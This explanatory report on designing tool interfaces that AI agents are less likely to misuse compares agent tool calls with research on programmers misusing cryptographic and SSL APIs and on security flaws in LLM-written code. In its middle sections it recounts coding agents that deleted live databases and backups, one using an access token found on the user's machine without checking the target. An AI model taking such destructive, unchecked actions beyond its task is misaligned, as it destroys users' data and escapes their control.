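# Designing tool interfaces that AI agents are less likely to misuse

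## What is a tool interface, and what counts as misusing it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool can be almost any software, such as a web search, a database query, or a program that sends email or deletes files. The model works from a short text about each tool, called the *tool definition*, rather than operating the software directly. The definition contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a *parameter schema*, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's inputs, their types and allowed values, and which ones are required. The tool's interface consists of this definition and the results and error messages the tool returns.

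An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs. Research on programmers has traced much misuse of security-critical APIs to their design and documentation. A tool definition is also an API, but its caller is a model. Misuse here means wrong use that nobody intended, such as an agent deleting the wrong file while tidying a folder. It excludes people using agents for crime and attackers tricking agents with planted instructions, which are different problems.

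### The tool-call loop

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant for trains from Utrecht to Ghent on 4 April. The application, meaning the ordinary program that a developer has built around the model, sends the model this request along with the definitions of the tools on offer. One of them might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "find_trains",
  "description": "Lists trains between two stations on one day.",
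  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from":  {"type": "string"},
      "to":    {"type": "string"},
      "date":  {"type": "string", "description": "Written YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "class": {"type": "string", "enum": ["first", "second"]}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

The model replies with a structured request containing the name `find_trains` and values for its inputs. The application reads the request, runs the code behind `find_trains`, and sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added at the end. The model then either writes another call, which the application handles the same way, or gives its answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

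The model receives all of this as text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for GPT models, explains that the definitions are inserted into the system message (the standing instructions that accompany a conversation) in a syntax the models were trained on. The definitions take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, and the developer pays for them as input. Developers therefore have a reason to keep descriptions short, even when safety might call for longer ones.

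The model never sees the implementation. The definition above doesn't show whether `find_trains` reads a live timetable or last year's file, or whether it charges the user for each search. The model receives the schema and the returned result, as Anthropic makes clear, and has nothing else to work from. It also chooses its call without the manual, the comments in the source code or the confirmation box that a human user would see on a website, unless the application puts them into the context or the agent fetches them.

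In the simplest case, one developer writes both the application and its tools. But the tools often come from someone else through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic proposed for connecting models to outside software. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare have adopted MCP, and that its Python and JavaScript toolkits have over 20 million weekly downloads. An MCP *server* provides tools. A *client* inside the application requests the server's list of tools and puts their definitions into the model's context. In the paper's example, a user asks for Apple's third-quarter income. The model picks `get_financial_statement` from the list and fills in the ticker "AAPL" and the statement type. The client then passes the call to the server and brings back the figures.

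The person who wrote that description did not know which model would read it, or for what task. Hasan and colleagues point out that the description is both a specification of what the tool does and accepts and a prompt that makes the model more likely to make some calls and less likely to make others. A gap that a human reader would notice and ask about can instead change which calls the model makes.

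The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the situation. It recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but lets each application decide how, or whether, to provide for that. The protocol also keeps no session between calls. If a shop's server needs to remember a basket, it returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to copy into the next call. Agents therefore often have to copy identifiers from one call to another, and these identifiers look very similar.

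### Three kinds of error

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) separates three kinds of failure that evaluations of agents often lump together. The train example illustrates all three.

*Interface misuse* is a call that breaks the parameter schema. For example, the model might leave out a required date, or ask for "business" class when the schema allows only "first" and "second". Software can check the call against the schema and reject it before anything runs.

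An *execution failure* is a call that fits the schema but fails when the application runs it. For example, a search for trains may name a station that does not exist, or, in the software tasks that Sigdel and Baral used, a call may name a missing file. The tool returns an error, and the agent can try something else.

*Semantic misuse* is a call that fits the schema but is wrong for the task because it uses the wrong tool, target or value. For example, if the user asks for trains on 4 April and the model searches for 4 May, the tool still returns a normal list of trains.

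The line between the first two depends partly on the designer. In the definition above, the date is a string and the required format appears only in the description, so "next Tuesday" passes the schema check and fails later, if it fails at all. A stricter schema would make the same mistake interface misuse. Terms also vary. In the Model Context Protocol specification, "tool execution errors" include badly formatted dates and out-of-range values as well as failures of the underlying service, so figures on "execution errors" from different sources may not be comparable.

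Semantic misuse is much harder to detect, because no rule about the form of a call will reveal it. To count it, Sigdel and Baral had to list in advance the sequences of calls that would solve each task, then mark every valid call that fitted none of them. Their broad definition includes calls that are merely useless, such as repeating a search that has already found nothing. Outside a test environment, nobody has a list of correct sequences, and the application can't tell a correct deletion from a mistaken one.

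Sometimes the only harm from misusing a tool is extra cost. Hasan and colleagues describe a finance assistant whose users ask about narrow periods, such as last March. The tool's description mentions "start and end" but never defines them as parameters or gives a date format, so the model falls back on a parameter called `period` and fetches several years of share prices. Every call succeeds, and the signs of trouble are slow answers, rising costs and large payloads in the logs.

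With a tool that deletes things, the same kind of error can destroy data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the quoted words mean "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent used Prisma, a database management toolkit, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this comparison, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds, but the agent supplied the live database's address. That address was the type of value the parameter takes, so Prisma emptied the live database as designed and rebuilt it from an outdated set of files, affecting all 22 tables. Some minutes later the agent noticed the error and told the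 developer, who could restore most of the content from backups and other sources.

That delay is the main reason semantic misuse matters most for safety. An error message interrupts the agent and usually means the action did not happen. But a valid call on the wrong target returns a success, so the agent carries on and may build its next steps on the result.

A better-known case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Tom's Hardware, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system) when it deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with one call, in nine seconds. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access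 token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway's API a request to delete a storage volume. The token was valid and the request was well formed, so the API deleted the volume at once. Railway later recovered the data.

IDSA, an industry group for identity security, quotes the agent as saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had neither checked the volume's identifier nor read the documentation. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what produced the call, but this one describes the error correctly. The agent took the action it thought was right, but on the wrong target. The case falls slightly outside the subject, because the agent used a raw web API rather than a tool someone had defined for it.

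People who build such tools disagree about what is at fault. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) attributes these disasters to tools, not agents. Abdelwahab blames both, writing that agents often have no sense, or a wrong one, of what "production" means, while admitting that Railway's API provided no way to undo the damage. Neither writer is neutral, but both positions give a designer reason to work on the tool, since the designer can change it today and can do little about the model.

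### A badly designed tool

Consider an invented tool for handling storage volumes, the virtual disks on which a company keeps its data:

```
manage_volume(action, id, env="production", force=true)

"Manages storage volumes"
```

The values after the equals signs are defaults, which apply when the caller leaves the parameter out. Nothing in this definition is malformed, and a server could offer it to a model as it stands. Its faults are these:

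- The name covers everything from looking at a volume to destroying it. A model that wants to check how full a disk is must call the same tool that erases disks.
- `action` has no list of allowed values. The model has to guess whether the word is "delete", "remove" or "detach", and a wrong guess might be a valid word for something else.
- `id` is a bare string. It does not show which volume it belongs to, what that volume holds or whether anybody is using it.
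- Nobody can tell from the definition what happens when `id` belongs to a staging volume and `env` is "production", or whether the two environments share identifiers.
- If the caller leaves out `env`, the call goes to the live system.
- `force` is on unless the caller turns it off, and the definition gives no hint of what it forces. Presumably it skips a check.
- The description repeats the name in other words. It leaves out whether deletion is permanent, whether backups go with the volume, when not to use the tool and what the tool returns.

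Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old test volume. The agent finds an identifier in a configuration file and writes `manage_volume(action="delete", id="vol-7f3a")`. The call fits the schema, runs against production with the check switched off, and returns "OK". The company has lost either a test disk or its customer records, depending on which volume the copied identifier refers to.

### The programmer and the agent as readers

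OpenAI advises developers to apply an "intern test" to each function by asking whether a human could use it correctly given only what the model gets. `manage_volume` clearly fails this test. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that people and models make the same mistakes, even though they read under very different conditions.

A programmer who needs to delete volumes from a script typically reads the documentation once, perhaps with the source code open and a colleague to ask. The programmer then writes the code, can test it on something harmless, and can have someone review it before it runs. The code may then run unchanged for years. Any mistake in it will be repeated on every run, though anyone who reads the code can find it. Improving the documentation later will not fix the mistake, because the programmer has no reason to reread it.

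An agent reads the tool definition afresh in each session and doesn't remember earlier near misses unless the application supplies a record of them. It chooses the call's values from the conversation and earlier results, and the application often runs the call immediately, without review. The same definition can produce a correct call one day and a wrong one the next. But when a designer improves the definition, every agent that loads it from then on reads the new version, whereas people who write API documentation can't count on human readers to see their revisions.

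Programmers and agents also see different information. Earlier in April 2026, another Railway customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee explained the deletion rules in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. Customers had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through the dashboard, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as a sentence in the API documentation warned. A programmer writing a deletion script might well have seen that warning. The agent at PocketOS, by its own account, never opened the documentation, and the request it sent contained no warning.

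The contrast isn't absolute. Some tools are familiar to a model before the session starts. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for shell commands and file editing, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Applications can hold a call until a person approves it, which restores something like code review. Models can also work more like programmers by writing short programs that call tools. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends this for stages with a predictable flow. It recommends direct calls for single actions and for work that needs approval, so a deletion should usually be a direct call.

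Whether findings about programmers also predict what agents will do may well depend on the finding. Some carry-over would not be surprising, since models learned to write calls largely from programmers' code and documentation. But the findings involve different mechanisms. A default affects any caller who omits the parameter, human or not. A warning helps only a reader who has it in view when choosing and gives it weight. Code review helps only if there is a pause between writing the code and running it.

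## Why do programmers misuse security-critical APIs?

Suppose a programmer encrypts users' notes with a key written into the app's code. The notes look scrambled on disk and every test passes, but anyone who downloads the app can extract the key and read them. This is *security API misuse*, meaning code that runs but breaks a condition the API's security depends on. Like an agent's semantic misuse, it produces no error message, so the programmer has no particular reason to look again. Researchers have studied it most closely in cryptography, where experts can write down many of the conditions in advance and check code against them.

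### How common is misuse?

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, built a tool that reads an app's compiled code and traces where its keys and other cryptographic inputs come from. They ran it on 11,748 Android apps that used cryptographic APIs, and checked six rules:

- Do not encrypt in ECB mode, which lets patterns in the data show through.
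- When encrypting in CBC mode, a common alternative, start from a random value.
- Do not use a constant encryption key.
- When turning a password into a key, mix in a random value (a *salt*), not a constant one.
- Repeat that calculation at least 1,000 times, to slow down anyone who is guessing passwords.
- Do not start the random number generator from a constant.

Of these apps, 10,327 broke at least one rule, which is 88%.

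Some detected misuses do no harm in context, however, and a tool that reads code can't tell which. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, ran a different tool on 936 open-source Java projects, most of them developed by company employees. Of the 210 projects that used cryptography, 185 had at least one misuse, which is again 88%. They picked 157 of the tool's reports at random and read the code behind them. They could not judge 31, and nine of the other 126 came from code where security was not at stake. For example, one machine-learning library used MD5, a hash function that computes a short fingerprint of data. Attackers can now forge MD5 fingerprints, but the library used them only to check that an array had not changed during a run, and no attacker was involved.

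Other reports were correct but gave the programmer little to act on. Twenty-two flagged secrets stored as text strings. Java cannot reliably wipe strings from memory, but some other APIs deliver passwords only as strings. Thirteen flagged deliberate mistakes in the test files of a program that looks for mistakes. When Wickert and colleagues reported 55 misuses to maintainers, they received replies about 22. One project fixed its code, and 15 replied in effect that their code did not need fixing.

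This objection weakens the counts more than the case that misuse is common. Wickert and colleagues still rated 43% of the misuses they found as high severity, including hard-coded keys and outdated connection protocols. And the six rules that Egele and colleagues checked don't cover hash functions, where the harmless uses were concentrated. A programmer who encrypts something presumably wants it to stay secret. But "at least one misuse" is a coarse measure, since an app with one weak setting in an obscure part of its code counts the same as an app with a key that anybody can read. It also doesn't measure how many of these apps an attacker could break.

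### What programmers find difficult

*Jumping Through Hoops* (Nadi, Krüger and colleagues, 2016) combined four small studies of Java programmers to find out where they get stuck.

Two researchers sorted the 100 most-viewed questions about Java cryptography on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by the main obstacle each person faced. Seven questions were off topic. In 53 of the other 93, the person knew roughly what they wanted but not which API calls to make, in what order, or with what parameters. One person, for example, called a method that encrypts part of the data but ignored the encrypted bytes it returned, so decryption later gave the wrong result. Lack of knowledge about cryptography was the main obstacle in only 14 questions, such as one about how to decrypt a hash, which is impossible by design. These proportions are rough, because the researchers agreed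 only moderately about the obstacles (a kappa score of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The programmers were asking about common tasks. Symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, was the most frequent topic of their questions. It was also the most frequent task in the 100 code repositories that Nadi and colleagues examined, appearing in 64 of them.

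They also collected 48 survey answers, 11 from people who had asked questions on Stack Overflow and 37 from other Java developers. In the larger group, 65% said the cryptographic API they used most often was hard to use, although most rated themselves as knowledgeable about cryptography. About a third frequently struggled to find the right sequence of calls, and about a third to find the right parameters. Nobody reported frequent trouble deciding which concept they needed, such as encryption or hashing.

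Participants most often complained that the APIs were too low-level. With a low-level API, the programmer has to combine parts such as a cipher, a mode, a padding scheme and a key generator, while a high-level API handles a whole task, such as encrypting a file with a password. "Most developers need simple high-level abstractions, not the complete toolbox," one participant wrote. Ten of the 21 people who described their obstacles said something similar, and nine mentioned poor documentation.

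All this evidence is about how hard the APIs are to use, not whether the resulting code is secure. Programmers ask for help when their code fails, but if insecure code works, they have no reason to ask and probably won't mention the problem in a survey either.

### Defaults that raise no questions

The standard example is one line of Java:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES")
```

AES is a well-regarded cipher, but on its own it encrypts only a short, fixed-size block of data. A *mode* determines how it encrypts anything longer. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of text become identical blocks of encrypted text. An eavesdropper who can't read a message may still be able to tell that it is the same as yesterday's.

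The line above doesn't specify a mode. Egele and colleagues explain that only the cipher's name is mandatory, and that Java and Android both default to ECB when the programmer leaves the mode out. To get a different mode, the programmer has to know that the quoted string can have three parts and write something like "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding". Someone who chose AES because they read it was the right choice therefore ends up with weak encryption, and may not know there was a mode to choose. The data still decrypts correctly, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem.

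One programmer whom Nadi and colleagues surveyed complained about this default. But making that complaint takes some knowledge of cryptography, and people with that knowledge are the least likely to need protection from the default.

### A setting that looked like a switch

A safe default doesn't protect programmers who override it. The best-known example comes from SSL, the protocol (since succeeded by TLS) that protects connections on the internet. When a program connects to a server over SSL, the server presents a certificate. The program should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it names the host the program meant to reach. Without the host name check, an attacker with a valid certificate for another domain can intercept the connection and read everything sent over it.

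In 2012 Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested how software other than web browsers checks certificates. They presented programs with certificates they should have rejected, including a genuine one issued for a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. Payment libraries, cloud storage tools and a bank's mobile app accepted such certificates and then sent their secrets.

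Amazon's payment library for the PHP language relied on cURL, a widely used library for transferring data. cURL had an option called `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, and it went wrong as follows:

1. The option took the values 0, 1 and 2. The default was 2, which carried out the full host name check.
2. The name reads like a yes-or-no question, and Amazon's programmers, wanting the check, set the option to `true`.
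3. The value `true` became 1.
4. At 1, cURL no longer checked that the certificate belonged to the right host. It reported no error and the connection worked.

If the programmers had left that line out, their customers would have been safe. PayPal's developers added the same bug to one of their libraries when they updated an earlier version whose checks were already broken.

Programmers at both companies were trying to turn a security check on, so carelessness is a poor explanation. They apparently thought they knew what the option meant, and nothing that happened afterwards showed them otherwise. After reading that cURL's interface was "almost perversely bad", its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, responded on the project's mailing list in a post that borrows the paper's title, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Stenberg, 2012). He took the complaint to be that the option has three values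 and is not a simple boolean (true or false). That seems right but incomplete. The mistake also depended on the option's name sounding like a switch, on `true` being silently converted into a number, and on that number having a weaker meaning. Changing any one of these would have prevented the mistake, so we can't tell from this case which matters most.

cURL was not unusual. Georgiev and colleagues found that one of Java's interfaces skipped the host name check whenever a certain field was empty, a fact that its reference guide mentioned only in passing. Another library, GnuTLS, reported some certificate errors with a negative number and others with zero, and the text browser Lynx looked only for negative ones. These are cases without a denominator, so they can't tell us how often programmers fall into such traps. The diagnosis of misunderstanding is also largely the researchers' reading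 of the code. It is a plausible reading, though, given that two large payment companies made the same mistake.

### Fewer choices

To find out whether a better API leads to more secure code, researchers have to give similar programmers different APIs. Acar, Backes and colleagues did this for their 2017 paper, *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They invited Python programmers from GitHub and assigned each of them one of five cryptographic libraries. Three of these (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) are advertised as easy to use. The other two were PyCrypto, the most popular, and M2Crypto.

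About half of the 256 people in the final sample had to create a symmetric encryption key, store it in a password-protected file, and use it to encrypt text. The rest had to check a certificate and do tasks with asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private one to decrypt. The researchers counted a working solution as secure only if every security choice in it was acceptable.

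The table lists the mistakes people made when encrypting text with a symmetric key. The last column compares each library with PyCrypto on the odds that a working symmetric solution was secure (the ratio of secure to insecure solutions).

| Library | People | Weak cipher | Weak mode | Fixed or empty starting value | Odds of a secure solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 1 |
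| M2Crypto | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2.2 (not significant) |
| cryptography.io | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.3 |
| Keyczar | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| PyNaCl | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |

The three simplified libraries have zeros because they choose the cipher and the mode themselves, so the programmer cannot choose badly. The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. For Keyczar, the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 95.

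A comparison within cryptography.io supports the same conclusion. The library has a simple layer, called "recipes", and a low-level layer called "hazmat", for hazardous materials. Recipes covered most of the symmetric tasks, but the asymmetric tasks required hazmat. Cryptography.io was the only one of the five libraries with which people wrote less secure code for the asymmetric tasks than for the symmetric ones. Acar and colleagues suspect that the change of layer caused this.

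Simplifying a library did not help with the parts of a task it left out. PyNaCl removed some dangerous choices, but it had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, although the storage task required one. Many users wrote their own, often by running the password through a plain hash function, and the researchers marked 17 such attempts at the symmetric task as insecure.

Keyczar's users produced only 23 working solutions across all the tasks. Of these, 18 were secure, which is a high proportion, but it leaves out everyone who failed or gave up. In a real project, those people would probably have switched to another library, perhaps PyCrypto, which participants liked better and used less securely.

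### Documentation and copied examples

Keyczar's main problem was its documentation, an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples. One participant wrote in ASCII art, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." PyCrypto was harder to use safely, but people could find working code for it. Across the libraries, pasting code into a task roughly tripled the odds that the solution worked.

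Whether the pasted code was secure depended on where people found it. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, for one task, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. The first search results for encryption with PyCrypto used DES. For M2Crypto, whose official documentation had no examples, the first results used AES, and none of its users chose a weak cipher. The researchers had asked everyone to keep to the official documentation if possible, but people who couldn't find what they needed there used code they found elsewhere.

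Documentation sometimes gives a good example without explaining the reason behind it. The documentation of cryptography.io showed how to turn a password into a key with a random salt, but didn't explain why the salt should be random. Ten of its users' solutions still had a fixed salt. Other documentation has similar gaps. PyCrypto's manual had no warning that its default mode was ECB, and Egele and colleagues note that Java's documentation for CBC encryption didn't mention that the starting value must not be constant.

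So good documentation and examples could make up for a complicated API in getting code to run, but not in making it secure. The experiment compared whole libraries, and the two that did well on both functionality and security, cryptography.io and PyNaCl, combined simple interfaces with good examples. This makes it harder to say how much each contributed to security, and Acar and colleagues acknowledge that separating them would take further work.

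### Confidence and attention

After the tasks, the researchers showed participants their own code and asked whether they thought it was secure. In 78 of 396 tasks (20%), the programmer wrongly thought it was, and so had no reason to read further or ask a colleague. No library made this error significantly more or less likely, so the simplified libraries didn't clearly improve people's judgement of their own work.

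Neither years of Python experience nor previous use of the assigned library predicted whether a solution was secure. People with a background in security did somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only 22% of those asked to validate a certificate got their code to work, and none of the working solutions were secure.

These people were also paying more attention to security than most programmers at work. Their instructions described an app for volunteers who document abuses such as child labour and human trafficking, and whose phones hostile parties might seize and hack. In ordinary work the danger often goes unmentioned. Naiakshina and colleagues found that computer science students who built password storage stored the passwords safely only when the instructions asked for it. A laboratory study by Oliveira and colleagues, which Acar and colleagues cite, likewise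 found that developers did not usually think of security as a priority, but that detailed prompting helped.

A student who stores a password safely only when asked knows how to do it, or can find out, but doesn't think to do it otherwise. Better reference pages would help that student little, because the student has no reason to open them.

### Advice at the moment of the mistake

If programmers don't look for advice, an API can give it to them when they make a mistake. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto, without changing its API, to print a warning in the programmer's terminal when code ran with a weak cipher, mode or hash function. The warning gave the file and line, described the risk, and offered secure replacement code. It also included links for further reading and a way to switch the warning off.

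The 53 programmers in the final sample did two of the earlier experiment's symmetric tasks with either the altered or the ordinary version. In the altered group, 11 solutions triggered a warning, and the programmers then made 8 of them secure. In the ordinary group, 22 solutions would have triggered the same warning had it existed, and only one of these ended up secure. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even with so few people.

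Seven people saw a warning during the encryption task. Five of them fixed their code, one tried to suppress the warning, and one ignored it. Two of the five apparently couldn't get the suggested code to run and found another secure mode instead, so the warning still led them to a secure solution. Everyone who had seen a warning also correctly judged the security of their final code for the encryption task, whereas only 66% of judgements in comparable cases were correct in the ordinary group. The storage task showed no such benefit, so we can't safely conclude that warnings cure overconfidence.

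The warnings would probably help less in practice. They appeared for only half of the insecure solutions in the altered group, because the researchers had not written one for every kind of mistake. A fixed starting value, for example, produced no warning. Five more people saw a warning but left the study before finishing, and the results don't include them. The participants were also all seeing the warning for the first time. Web browser users learn to click past warnings they see often, and Gorski and colleagues left it to later work to test whether programmers do the same.

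The experiment also did not isolate the effect of timing. The people who saw a warning got specific advice and replacement code as well as a well-timed prompt, while the control group got nothing extra. The same text at the top of the manual might have had some of the same effect, though probably not on people who never opened it.

### Ten principles and a partial test of them

In 2016 the researchers Green and Smith condensed advice of this kind into ten principles for cryptographic APIs. In short, a good API should:

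1. build cryptography into ordinary functions, so that most programmers never handle it directly;
2. be powerful enough for both security and other needs;
3. be easy to learn without expertise in cryptography;
4. fit the way programmers already work;
5. be usable even without documentation;
6. be hard to misuse, with visible errors when someone does;
7. have safe and unambiguous defaults;
8. offer a testing mode, so that nobody has to weaken the real one;
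9. lead to code that is easy to read and maintain;
10. help with explaining problems to the end user.

`CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` satisfied the seventh of these, at least as far as safety goes, and badly failed the sixth.

In *Usability Smells*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019) checked the list of principles against problems that programmers actually had. They collected 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven cryptographic libraries and sorted the 2,317 relevant ones into 16 kinds of problem. For each kind, they judged which principle, if any, a library would have to neglect for the problem to arise. They grouped the results into four "usability smells", which are surface signs of a deeper fault. The smell called "needs a super sleuth" covers documentation that is missing, unclear or short of examples. Hasan and colleagues use the same metaphor for defective tool descriptions.

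Most of the problems matched at least one principle. Problems with installation and performance fitted poorly, and 36% of the questions about PyCrypto concerned building the library or getting it to run. Patnaik and colleagues suggest adding a principle to cover such problems. They left two kinds of problem out of the matching because they attributed them to the programmer: not knowing the basics of cryptography, and asking other people for an answer that the documentation already gave. Questions that the documentation already answered made up 17 of the 35 about one JavaScript library.

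The study tests whether the principles cover what programmers complain about. It can't show that following them makes code safer, and because its data are questions that programmers posted, it provides almost no evidence about some of them. Only 11 of the 2,022 questions about OpenSSL, the largest group, came from people who had used a function incorrectly and needed someone to point it out. An unsafe default causes no visible trouble, so hardly anyone will post a question about it. The experiment with five libraries provides much better evidence about safe defaults and removing dangerous choices.

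### Five claims to test

Together, the studies suggest five claims about interfaces. Researchers can test each one on any caller, including a model that writes code or calls tools, by changing one feature of the interface and counting the mistakes. Each claim comes with a proposed reason why people go wrong. A model may not make mistakes for the same reasons, in which case the remedy may not work either. The reasons are also less well supported than the claims. Acar and colleagues measured people's confidence, but effort and inattention are mostly inferred from what people did.

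1. If a parameter's name or type suggests a simpler meaning than the real one, callers will give it wrong values, even when they are trying to be careful. The proposed cause is overconfidence: people think the name has told them enough and don't look it up. A clearer name should then reduce mistakes with no change in what the parameter does.

2. Callers will mostly accept the default, so replacing an unsafe default with a safe one will prevent mistakes without anyone having to learn anything. Here the cause is inattention, often mixed with ignorance, since people don't think about a choice they can't see. The benefit should shrink if callers habitually fill in optional parameters, as Amazon's programmers did.

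3. An interface that offers whole tasks will lead to fewer insecure results than one that offers the parts, provided it covers everything the task needs. Ignorance is the likely cause, because most people don't know which combinations of parts are safe. If that is right, callers who do know should gain much less from the simpler interface.

4. Callers will copy the nearest working example, safe or unsafe, and an example will influence them more than advice in the surrounding text. People do this to save effort. A caller for whom reading is cheap should depend less on the example and take more notice of the text.

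5. A warning that appears in response to a mistake, along with a correction, will prevent more harm than the same words in the documentation. The proposed causes are inattention and overconfidence, since people who believe their code is secure don't go looking for advice. A fair test needs identical wording in both places, which Gorski and colleagues did not try.

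## Do language models make the same mistakes when they write security code?

Language models now write code for the same security APIs that programmers find difficult, so researchers can give models the same tasks and look for the same errors. This is the closest comparison between models and programmers, but it tests models as programmers writing code that runs later, not as agents calling tools.

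### ChatGPT in 2023

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, on 48 short tasks such as encrypting a message or checking a server's certificate. The researchers asked for 30 programs per task and did not mention secure coding. Of the programs that compiled and used the right API, about 70% contained a misuse, and for 23 of the tasks all of them did. All 20 kinds of misuse, including constant keys, ECB mode and certificate checks that accept any certificate, were already common in code written by people.

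For Java's cryptography library alone, the rate was 62%. An earlier study of Java projects on GitHub found mistakes in 64% of the uses of that library, and Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces mistakes about as often as they occur in its training code. The similar rates are some evidence for this, but they are only loosely comparable because the first counts programs written for set tasks and the second counts uses within real projects. GPT-4's rate also varied widely, from 3% for random numbers to 100% for symmetric encryption.

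They also partly blame Java's unsafe default for the frequent use of ECB. But in the example program they print, the model explicitly requested the weak mode by writing "AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding", so a safer default would have made no difference there.

### Newer models on the same tasks

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reused 12 of these security functions to test an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's older Llama 3.3. Each function had three differently worded tasks, and each model attempted every task 30 times under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 23,760 programs. The conditions differed in what the prompt added to the task: nothing, a security instruction, or some form of documentation.

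A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the API that the task required. The first author checked every valid program for 13 kinds of misuse and compared the results with those of an automated detector. When the prompt contained only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained a misuse. These rates aren't comparable with the 88% that Egele and colleagues found for Android apps, because each of these programs does only one job.

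The failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Every valid Llama program had a misuse in six of the 12 functions:

- symmetric encryption
- message authentication codes, which show whether someone has altered a message
- turning a password into a key
- opening an SSL connection
- checking a host name
- checking a certificate

Neither model's code had any detected misuse in asymmetric encryption or digital signatures, and GPT-5.5's had none in random number generation. GPT-5.5 mainly had problems turning passwords into keys, storing keys and opening SSL connections.

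Lu and colleagues point out that the difficult tasks involve several security decisions that the task description leaves out. For example, turning a password into a key takes a salt, a number of repetitions and a password, and a program can get each of them wrong. By contrast, GPT-4's misuse in asymmetric encryption was choosing too short a key, which involves only one number. Programmers struggled with the same kinds of task.

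The format of the test may have inflated the rates somewhat. The prompt asked for one self-contained program with a main function to test it, and that test needs a password to run. Some of the hard-coded passwords may therefore be placeholders, though a user who copies the program could easily leave them in.

### Reminders and documentation

One condition added a short instruction that included the sentence "You must always produce secure, modern code using the standard APIs." The instruction cut misuse by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 5.2 for Llama. It named no algorithm or parameter, so GPT-5.5 must have already had much of the knowledge it needed.

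In other conditions, Lu and colleagues added documentation to the prompt. They collected 2,954 passages about Java security, and a search program selected the five that best matched the task. Keyword search reduced misuse by 23.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.9 for Llama. Three search methods that match passages by meaning reduced it by 22 to 31 points for GPT-5.5 and 29 to 33 for Llama. Passages that the first author had picked by hand reduced it by 27.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 37.0 for Llama. So a general reminder gave GPT-5.5 about two-thirds of the benefit of hand-picked documentation, while Llama needed the details in the documentation.

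To compare kinds of documentation, the researchers then restricted one of the search methods to a single source at a time. The table gives the share of attempts that were valid and the share of valid programs that contained a misuse.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.5: valid | GPT-5.5: misuse | Llama 3.3: valid | Llama 3.3: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4% | 36.6% | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| Passages from all sources | 100% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 27.8% |
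| API reference | 98.2% | 23.1% | 85.3% | 45.7% |
| Developer guide | 99.5% | 14.0% | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| Code examples | 100% | 10.5% | 97.5% | 21.4% |
| Misuse patterns | 94.1% | 0% | 85.1% | 29.5% |

The API reference helped least. It describes what each function accepts, but a caller often can't tell from that which values are safe. Code examples worked well for both models. The examples were complete programs that the researchers had screened for misuse, unlike the blog posts that led some programmers to use obsolete ciphers.

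The ranking of the sources is tentative because the results cover only 12 functions and the uncertainty is wide. The only clear difference from searching all sources together was that GPT-5.5 improved when it searched just the misuse patterns. The collections also differed greatly in size, with 20 code examples and 13 misuse patterns compared with 1,645 passages of official guidance, so searches of the two smaller collections had far fewer irrelevant passages to choose from.

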